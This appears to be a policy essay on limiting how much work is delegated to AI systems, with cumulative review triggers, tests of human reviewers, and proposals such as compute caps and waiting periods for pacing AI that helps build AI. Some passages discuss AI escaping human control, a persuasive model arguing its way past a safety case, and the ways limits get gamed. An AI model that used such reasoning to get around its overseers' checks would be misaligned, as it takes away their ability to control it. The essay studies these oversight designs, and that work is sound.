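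Other triggers depend on the type of decision. California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions requires a person to take part in dismissals. Under such a ban, an AI system can still recommend every dismissal, as long as a manager decides each case. A Pentagon rule that took effect the same month requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions critical for security or safety, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains.

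Companies can require review when a purchase exceeds a set amount. An agent might be free to spend up to $500 on a purchase, for example, but need a manager's approval for anything larger. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows for such limits even on agents that can only propose a purchase. A limit on each purchase is easy to build into a payment system, but an agent or its owner can avoid it by splitting an order into smaller ones.

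### What these triggers miss

A benefits agency that settles 50,000 claims a month could install 12 AI tools over three years, each deciding a different 3% of the claims. If all the tools handled simple claims, an assessment like Canada's would put each of them at level 1 or 2, where the system may make the final decision. AI systems would then settle 36% of the claims, or 18,000 a month, but nobody would have reviewed that total because each assessment covered a single tool.

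Spending limits have the same gap, since agents that make 2,000 purchases of $400 each spend $800,000 without reaching the $500 limit once.

In military AI, it can be hard to say what counts as a single system. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a program that only finds or ranks targets. Several such programs could make most of the choices that lead to a strike while an operator still fires the weapon. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon, but it would let officials review the programs' combined effect.

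A change in general policy can also raise the level of delegation for many systems at once. The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it describes a future in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would be a move towards level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice did follow the doctrine, reviewers who examined one weapon at a time would not be prompted to consider the overall shift.

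### A trigger for the total

A cumulative trigger starts a review when the total reaches a set level, whichever system adds the last decision. The benefits agency could adopt a rule that if AI systems settle more than 25% of claims in any quarter, they may not take on new types of claim until an outside review has reported to the legislature. In the example, the eighth tool brings the share to 24% and the ninth to 27%, so the review starts before the agency installs the last three.

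As with the city's purchasing, the threshold can depend on how much work the staff could take back. At 25%, they would have to process a third more claims than they do now. The review should check whether they could, perhaps by switching the tools off for a day. It should also look at which errors the tools share and whether anyone other than the vendors still understands how the tools decide.

The rule depends on what counts as an AI system settling a claim. If the agency counts only claims that no person touched, it can keep the share at zero by having a clerk click "approve" on each one. A better definition counts a claim as settled by AI unless a person examined the evidence and was free to decide otherwise. The auditor can't observe how carefully the clerk thought, but case-management software records how long the clerk had the file open and whether they looked at the supporting documents.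 A claim that a clerk approved in five seconds would count towards the AI share.

The agency could set a lower threshold for more independent systems. It might start a review when AI systems settle 25% of claims in total, or when they settle 5% at level 5, where staff can only watch. It should also weight decisions by what is at stake, as with purchasing.

A company can also start a review when its agents' total monthly spending passes a set amount, in addition to the $500 threshold for single purchases.

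Another cumulative trigger uses the share of AI decisions that people reverse. If the benefits agency's staff normally reverse 3% of the decisions they check, the agency could start a review whenever the rate falls below 1%. The rate may fall because the AI system is making fewer mistakes, or because the staff have stopped looking for them. The agency needs a way to tell which before it lets AI systems make more decisions.

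### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers will keep looking. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and allowing the public to review that evidence.

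Later experiments support his doubts. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates, sometimes with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Professional experience may not help much. European Commission researchers tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions, and reported in 2025 that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair.

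Reviewers who have to answer for real decisions might take more care than the participants in these experiments, but they also face pressures that a short experiment leaves out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how people come to trust automated outputs too much, grow tired of repeated requests for approval and eventually approve them by reflex. Over the years they may also lose the knowledge needed to spot errors. None of this has to cause a visible failure, so an organisation can lose effective human review long before it finds out.

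Reid and colleagues recommend tracking figures that could reveal the problem, including the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, how long reviewers spend on each case (dwell time), and how often they refer cases upwards or overrule the AI system. The most informative figure is probably the share of seeded errors they catch. A seeded error is a wrong decision that the organisation inserts on purpose and removes before it can affect anyone. Airport security agencies test their staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags.

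Seeded errors make it possible to interpret the reversal rate. If reviewers catch seeded and real errors equally often, and never reverse a correct decision, then:

AI error rate = reversal rate / share of seeded errors caught

The benefits agency starts with a reversal rate of 3%, and its staff catch 75% of seeded errors. The AI system is therefore wrong in 4% of the cases staff check, and they miss a quarter of those errors. The table compares two explanations for a later fall in the reversal rate to 1%.

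| Situation | Reversal rate | Seeded errors caught | AI error rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3% | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| The AI system has improved | 1% | 75% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Reviewers have stopped looking | 1% | 25% | 4% | 3% |

The reversal rate is the same in the last two rows, but nine times as many errors get through when the reviewers have stopped looking. The agency doesn't need many seeded errors to detect a difference this large. If it inserts 100 and its staff catch 25, chance could move the result by about nine percentage points either way, which is far too little to confuse 25% with 75%.

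If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how well reviewers perform. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations also use past cases. An expert with plenty of time works out the right answer to each case, and the organisation then checks how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload. They also advise leaving a proportion of decisions entirely to people, so that staff stay in practice. Reviewers should be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and undo its actions, because someone who can only approve has little reason to look closely.

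Reid and colleagues consulted companies about current practice but didn't run trials of these controls. Seeded errors can reliably show that oversight has failed, but there is less evidence that they make reviewers more careful. Therefore, if staff catch fewer than, say, 60% of seeded errors in a month, the agency should stop counting their approvals as human decisions. This raises the AI share, which may then cross the 25% line.

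### When review becomes a formality

Even conscientious reviewers can only do so much in a day. An organisation can work out in advance whether it has enough of them:

hours needed per day = decisions per day × share flagged for review × minutes per review / 60

A larger agency has 40 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, which gives it 240 hours of review time a day. Its AI systems flag 10% of their decisions for review. The agency tested its reviewers with seeded errors and found that they need 12 minutes per case to catch most of them. At 12,000 decisions a day, the 1,200 flagged cases take up all 240 hours. The table shows what happens if the number of decisions doubles every four months, as in the city's purchasing example, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

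| Month | AI decisions per day | Flagged for review | Hours needed | Minutes available per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 12 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 480 | 6 |
| 8 | 48,000 | 4,800 | 960 | 3 |
| 12 | 96,000 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 1.5 |

After a year, each reviewer has 90 seconds for a case that takes 12 minutes to review. The agency can still report truthfully that a person reviewed every flagged decision. The change in any single month is not obvious, and staff who get slightly faster each week may even look more productive.

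Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a capacity threshold, the maximum number of reviews one person can do properly in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. At 24,000 decisions a day, the benefits agency would have to hire 40 more reviewers or limit its AI systems to 12,000 a day.

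Flagging 5% of decisions instead of 10% would also bring the workload back to 240 hours, at no cost. This is sometimes reasonable, and Reid and colleagues accept that automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, so that people can concentrate on the rest. But an agency that is short of staff will be tempted to call a case low-risk because it has nobody to review it. Before it flags fewer cases, the agency should have staff check a random sample of those it would no longer flag, at the full 12 minutes each. It should make the change only if they find very few serious errors.

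Hiring can keep up for a while, but by the end of the year the agency would need 320 reviewers, eight times as many as it started with, to give each case 12 minutes. If it takes four months to hire and train reviewers, and the load doubles in that time, the agency has to start hiring when its current staff are only half occupied. An agency that adopted AI to save on staff is unlikely to keep hiring this far ahead for long, so eventually the trigger has to slow the agents.

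The Pentagon's experience suggests that even a wealthy organisation may not hire the people its rules assume. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the division in charge of the military's responsible use of AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines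 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division doesn't conduct the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, but its vacancies show that an organisation can expand its use of AI faster than its oversight.

The benefits agency can build the slowdown into its software, so that it doesn't depend on a manager being willing to act. The software holds each flagged decision until a reviewer has examined it, and gives no reviewer more than 30 cases a day, which is six hours' work at 12 minutes each. If the AI systems produce 2,400 flagged decisions a day and the staff can review 1,200, the queue grows by 1,200 a day. After 20 working days it holds 24,000 claims, which would take the staff another 20 days to review. When the queue reaches a set length, the software stops sending new claims to the AI systems.

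This design would make claimants wait longer, and the delay would harm some of them. The agency could pay urgent claims provisionally and review them afterwards, since a mistaken payment is usually easier to correct than an eviction caused by a late one. For other claims, a growing queue shows that the agency has delegated more decisions than its staff can supervise. Without the queue, managers would have to infer this from the dwell times, and claimants and legislators might never learn of it.

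## A worked case: limiting the part AI plays in building AI

AI companies use their current models to build the next ones, so they are delegating their own research as well as selling tools that let others delegate. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI models helping to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. The stakes are higher here than in purchasing or benefits, because if AI systems did nearly all AI research, people might stop understanding the models that every other organisation relies on. Anthropic has published figures for how much it delegates, and by late 2026 several people had proposed specific limits.

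### The share of research that Claude leads

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still set the goals, and Anthropic saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. In one test, researchers took 129 moments when a person had led a research session in the wrong direction, and asked several models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the person's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from its best model in April 2026 64% of the time. The researchers had picked moments when the person's choice could have been better, so the test doesn't show that Claude generally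 has better judgement than they do.

The amount of code an AI system writes reveals little about who made the decisions. In September 2026, the company introduced a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

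| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none had reached AL5.

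A person supervises all the work that Claude "leads", but the index doesn't show how closely. Anthropic's other figures suggest that software does most of the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them.

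Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. If a consequence depended on the index, a version of the system whose authority was at stake would be doing the rating. Outside researchers could check the index by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. With 400 tasks and a true share of 26%, the sampling error would usually be no more than about four percentage points.

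METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already examined a related question while working inside Anthropic from August to October. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and little from AI working alone. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

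### How early the line would have to be

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months means the share doubled at least 4.7 times, or once every five and a half weeks. At that rate, a company that reported the share once a quarter could miss a fivefold rise between two reports.

Suppose people decided that AI systems should lead no more than half of a company's AI research. The odds version of the lead-time formula suits a limit this high. The odds rose at least 35-fold in the six months to August. At that rate, the line would have to be at:

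| Time to detect and respond | Line for a 50% limit |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 3% |

By August, Anthropic had passed two of these three lines. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, Claude would lead 92% of the work by February 2027. That projection rests on only two measurements, and growth may have come in jumps as new models arrived. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to delegate. Monthly figures would resolve much of this uncertainty and take little extra work, since software already does the rating.

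### Four designs

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories, who included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, didn't say which tools they wanted. A limit could apply to the share of work that AI leads or to one of three other quantities.

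| Design | What people measure | Who could check it | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the share of work AI leads | Ratings of research tasks | Evaluators who can read internal records | A review, or a halt to further delegation |
| Cap on compute for capabilities research | Chip-hours by purpose | An auditor with the computing logs | The company moves computing power to other uses |
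| Waiting period for new models | The date training ended, and which jobs use the model | An auditor with logs of model use | The new model stays out of capabilities research until the wait ends |
| Capability threshold with a safety case | Test results, and the company's argument that the model is safe | Testers and officials able to judge the argument | An authority blocks training or deployment |

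Anthropic publishes its index to inform the public, so a regulator would still have to set a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed, since a company could keep it at 25% while doubling its research. The share probably works best as a trigger for review. The other three designs are meant to limit how fast AI improves, which would give people more time to understand each model.

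### Capping compute, step by step

On 18 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a plan for a compute cap. The plan would have companies disclose how they use their computing power and then move most of it away from capabilities research, which makes models more capable.

The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used and, depending on the type of job, details such as who ran it, which model and data it involved, and whether the results feed into training. The log has to cover all the company's chips, because otherwise the company could follow the rules on some of them and do forbidden work on the rest.

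Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, so that an hour on a chip three times as powerful counts as three. People and AI classifiers then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle because of downtime, spare machines or new equipment it hasn't started using.

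The company then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to other research, and 7% is idle. The report separately marks any customer use that the company trains on, because this training also improves its models.

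The cap comes last. Larsen and Dean modelled a 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027. The company in the example would have to cut the computing power it uses for this research to less than a quarter of its former level. It could use the freed computing power to serve more customers, and the revenue would offset some of the cost.

A cap set as a share of computing power allows more research as the company buys more chips. If total computing power doubled every year, the example company would return to its old amount of capabilities research after about two years, while still obeying the 15% limit. A cap set as a fixed amount avoids this. One variant from the same group would limit spending on AI research to 10% of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026.

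Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any single detail. They are more confident in disclosure, which they think would strengthen nearly every approach to slowing AI, because competitors and the public could then believe a company that said it was slowing down.

### What counts as capabilities research

The cap depends on distinguishing capabilities work from other work, and nobody has defined that distinction precisely. Larsen and Dean count work that improves both capabilities and safety as capabilities work. The category clearly includes training stronger models, preparing their data, and running experiments on better algorithms, along with the AI agents that help with these tasks. Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

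Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard step in making chatbots useful. A method that catches errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and better at designing experiments. The researchers may not know which effect will be larger until they have finished.

Larsen and Dean argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use exempt computing power for large gains in capability. But a classification mistake matters more when the cap is tighter. If a company with a 15% cap classifies another 5% of its computing power as safety research when that work really improves capabilities, the company does a third more capabilities research than the rule allows. For a company with a 64% cap, the same mistake would add only 8%.

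Anthropic disclosed that only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems were driving. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, any part of that 6% that also improved capabilities would count towards the cap.

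An earlier proposal from the same group avoids most of the problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested minimums instead of a cap: perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers, and 25% for safety research that the company does in public. Auditors would only check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether the work was really safety research. A company could still use the 25% to improve capabilities, but it would be giving the improvements to its competitors. Some of those competitors would be foreign, so the exceptions would need care.

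### Making new models wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The fourth is a speed limit, and the fifth makes further development depend on improvements in safety.

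The speed limit is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Until the period ended, a company couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei wants to draw a line between two extremes. At one, companies use AI for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data, as they have long done. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that no company should do it.

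Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to at least January.

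A wait gives researchers time to test a new model before it influences its successor, so a hidden flaw is less likely to spread from one generation to the next. But the word "significantly" leaves room for gradual change. Suppose the law applied only to models that scored at least ten points higher than the previous one on some test. A company could release five updates that each added three points, and none would have to wait, although the last would score 15 points higher than the original. Comparing each update with the last model that had completed a wait would fix this, because the fourth update would then be 12 points higher and would have to wait.

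A rule based on a model's age doesn't require a test score. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies might use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would apply to every new model, however small the improvement.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks whether it keeps to the 14 days, and that Amodei didn't promise to log or publish which jobs used the new model. The company also decides what counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check both, but companies have intellectual property to protect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not granted the full access they promised. The log that Larsen and Dean propose would also help, since it would record which model each job used.

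Others think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous models. A 14-day wait for each would then add up to 84 days.

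### How much time each limit might buy

The delay could be much shorter than the sum of the waits, because a company can continue its research with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to two milestones. The first is an AI system as good as the best human researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is a system that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

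| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The legal version exempts small improvements, so it would probably achieve less. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay.

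Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% compute cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI research. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a company's computing power doubles every year, and better methods triple what it can do with each chip over the same period, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of the total would divide the computing power for that research by 4.3, which sixfold growth would make up in about ten months. The cut would also slow the search for better methods and lengthen the delay, while AI systems that sped up research would shorten it.

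A cap therefore looks more effective than a 90-day wait, although the estimates refer to different milestones and come from a single group that favours caps. Larsen and Dean would use a year of delay to put more durable rules in place, because they expect that the delay alone would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking over.

### Input caps or safety cases

Amodei's fifth principle would let an authority block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. One way to apply it is to require a safety case, a documented argument that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If independent auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop until it addressed their concerns.

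The AI Futures Project published a case against this approach on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that reviewing each deployment comes too late and covers too little. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Someone could also steal a company's discoveries before it deployed anything and build the dangerous model instead.

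Westover's second main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval. He expects the result to be "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval. Regulators might also favour some companies over others, or withhold approval for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. His worries that approval could be too lenient and that it could be too strict are consistent if nobody can judge safety cases reliably.

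A tripwire could also create harmful incentives. If a model's bad behaviour can stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal that behaviour, and to keep powerful models in-house. A promise to stop later is also hard to believe, while a company that gives up something today shows competitors and foreign governments that it is serious.

Westover would start with simple limits. These might bar companies from using any model from the past six months, or any made after January 2026, for AI research. They could also cap computing power for AI research, possibly at zero. In the meantime, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk.

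The best reply to this position appeared twelve days before Westover published it, in Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Leicht accepts that input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would prepare three kinds of limit and combine them in sequence: caps on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress. A company that got around the input caps would still face the other two limits.

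A cap on inputs also treats safe and dangerous research alike. Suppose a company could choose a training method that needed ten times as much computing power but produced a model people could understand much better. A compute cap would push it towards the riskier method that needed less computing power, while a limit on risk would reward the safer one. Lifland and colleagues made this argument themselves in August, when they called a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. They gave the example of requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month. That would still allow about 11% a year, and assessors can't yet measure risks this small.

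The two sides therefore disagree less about the ideal rule than about whether anyone can apply it yet. Westover's argument seems stronger for the next year or two. A safety case is written by the company seeking approval, perhaps with help from the model under review, so it gives a persuasive model a chance to argue its way past the limit, which a fixed line is meant to prevent. Counting chip-hours leaves much less room for persuasion, except over what counts as capabilities research. Safety cases could still be used to stop a model that the cap allowed, but they shouldn't exempt a company from the cap until assessors have shown that they can tell good ones from bad.

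OpenAI supports slowing down but hasn't settled on a design. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei in September that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. On 30 November, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading companies to make the same commitment. This is a statement of intent rather than a tripwire as defined here because, as Tech Trenches points out, it has no numerical threshold, timeline or named enforcer.

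Any of these limits could also help competitors abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A year's delay would erase the present lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace, but they would probably slow down too because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Because the lead is short and making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, Lifland concludes that doing so probably requires an agreement with China.

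Slowing AI also delays new medicines and other benefits, so Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend starting with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Requiring companies to disclose their compute use seems to be one such policy. The only burden on research would be the cost of keeping and auditing the logs, and if a regulator later needed to impose a cap, it would already know how much compute each company was using and for what.

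## How people, firms and AI systems get around a line

Leicht objects that companies could game compute caps fairly easily, and this objection applies to some extent to any numerical limit. Gaming a limit means keeping to its letter while defeating its purpose. It usually takes one of four forms, and each tends to leave a different trace in the records. The examples below use an imaginary law that requires a yearly audit of any company running 100 or more AI agents that can spend money.

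| Form of gaming | Example | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below | A company stops at 99 agents | Too many companies just under 100, and too few just above |
| Splitting | A company divides 180 agents between two subsidiaries | Small entities that share an owner, a supplier or a founding date |
| Relabelling | A company reclassifies half its agents as "assistants" because a clerk approves their payments, though he approves everything | An exempt category that grows suddenly while the work stays the same |
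| Distorting the measurement | A company switches agents off on the day of the count | Reported figures that don't match independent records, such as suppliers' bills |

### Staying just below

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. The way firm sizes clustered around the threshold implied that crossing it cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

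The cost to the whole economy is less certain. Garicano and colleagues' main estimate is 3.4% of GDP, which falls to 1.3% if wages adjust fully. In an earlier version, using data from 2002 to 2007, they put the loss below 1% if wages were flexible and above 5% if wages couldn't fall. They also found in that version that workers lost most from the rules and small firms gained most.

Economists use the term "bunching" for an unusual cluster of cases just under a threshold. To measure it, they set aside the cases near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and use the curve to estimate how many cases would have been near the threshold without the rule. Here are some invented figures for the law on AI agents.

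| Agents per company | Companies expected from the curve | Actual companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 160 | 230 | +70 |
| 100–109 | 140 | 70 | −70 |
| 110–119 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 120–129 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Chance would typically move a count of 160 by about 13 either way, so it can't plausibly explain an excess of 70. Near the threshold, the curve predicts about 15 companies for each number of agents. Seventy companies therefore correspond to a range of about five agents (70 / 15 ≈ 4.7), which suggests that the companies holding back are mostly those that would otherwise have had 100 to 104. If they all stopped at 99, the law prevented only about 210 agents from operating. If each extra agent earns a company $40,000 a year, giving up as many as five suggests that companies think the audit costs roughly $200,000.

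People also like round numbers, so a cluster can appear at one even without a rule. Researchers can check for this by looking for similar clusters in the years before the rule took effect, or at round numbers with no legal significance.

Firms that appear to stay just below a threshold may instead be under-reporting their size. In 2022, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared French employers' own declarations with payroll records and attributed much of the cluster of firms at 49 employees to under-reporting.

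### Split deposits and disputed user counts

Under rules from the early 1970s, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Some customers made several smaller deposits to avoid the report, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime even if the money was legal. Banks add up each customer's cash deposits over a business day. They file a separate report on suspicious activity if deposits over several days look deliberately kept small.

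Splitting a deposit to stay under a reporting threshold can attract more attention than it avoids. Someone who deposits $36,000 at once produces one of the roughly 20 million routine reports that the Treasury receives each year. If the same person deposits $9,000 on each of four days, the bank may file a suspicious activity report, and the Treasury receives fewer than a quarter as many of those.

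A series of deposits just under a reporting limit doesn't prove a bad motive. In 2017, the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency reviewed a sample of 278 investigations into split deposits and found that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of them. Some shopkeepers keep their deposits small because their insurance covers only $10,000 in cash. Regulators who looked for budgets split between AI agents would probably make similar mistakes, since a family may have two agents for reasons unrelated to any limit.

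The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms count their own users and publish the figure every six months. Too few platforms are close to the threshold for a statistical estimate of bunching just below it, so officials have to examine the counts one by one.

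Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023, but the European Commission investigated and that December placed it above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Telegram reported about 41 million users in February 2024, and six months later said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The retailer Zalando had more than 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the rest bought Zalando's own goods and the Act covers sales by outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen only its own goods.

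A company can also report a count just below a threshold without trying to stay under it. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. It reported about 120 million for the following six months, more than two and a half times the threshold, so it evidently wasn't holding growth back.

### Weak lines between states

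Political scientists have studied similar behaviour in disputes between states, where the penalty for crossing a red line may be war. The American political scientist Dan Altman studies the fait accompli, in which a state takes something limited without permission and bets that its opponent will accept the loss. States gain territory this way much more often than by threats. Poliscidata's summary of his data counts 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state give up territory. Seizing territory often doesn't lead to war. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only the seizure of the Falklands did.

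Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that challengers look for four weaknesses in a red line that let them take as much as possible without openly crossing it. An arbitrary line sits at a point with no natural significance, so a step across it looks much like the step before. An imprecise line leaves people unsure where it is. The defender can't observe an unverifiable line well enough to prove a crossing. An incomplete line leaves another route to the same gain.

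Limits on AI can be incomplete, imprecise, unverifiable or arbitrary. The EU's compute threshold is precise but incomplete, because it leaves out compute used at run time. Amodei's waiting period is imprecise, because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A compute cap would be unverifiable if a company had chips that its auditor didn't know about. A 20% limit on AI purchasing is arbitrary, as almost any number above zero would be. A ban on AI systems owning property is incomplete, because a person can hold the title while an AI system makes the decisions, but it isn't arbitrary.

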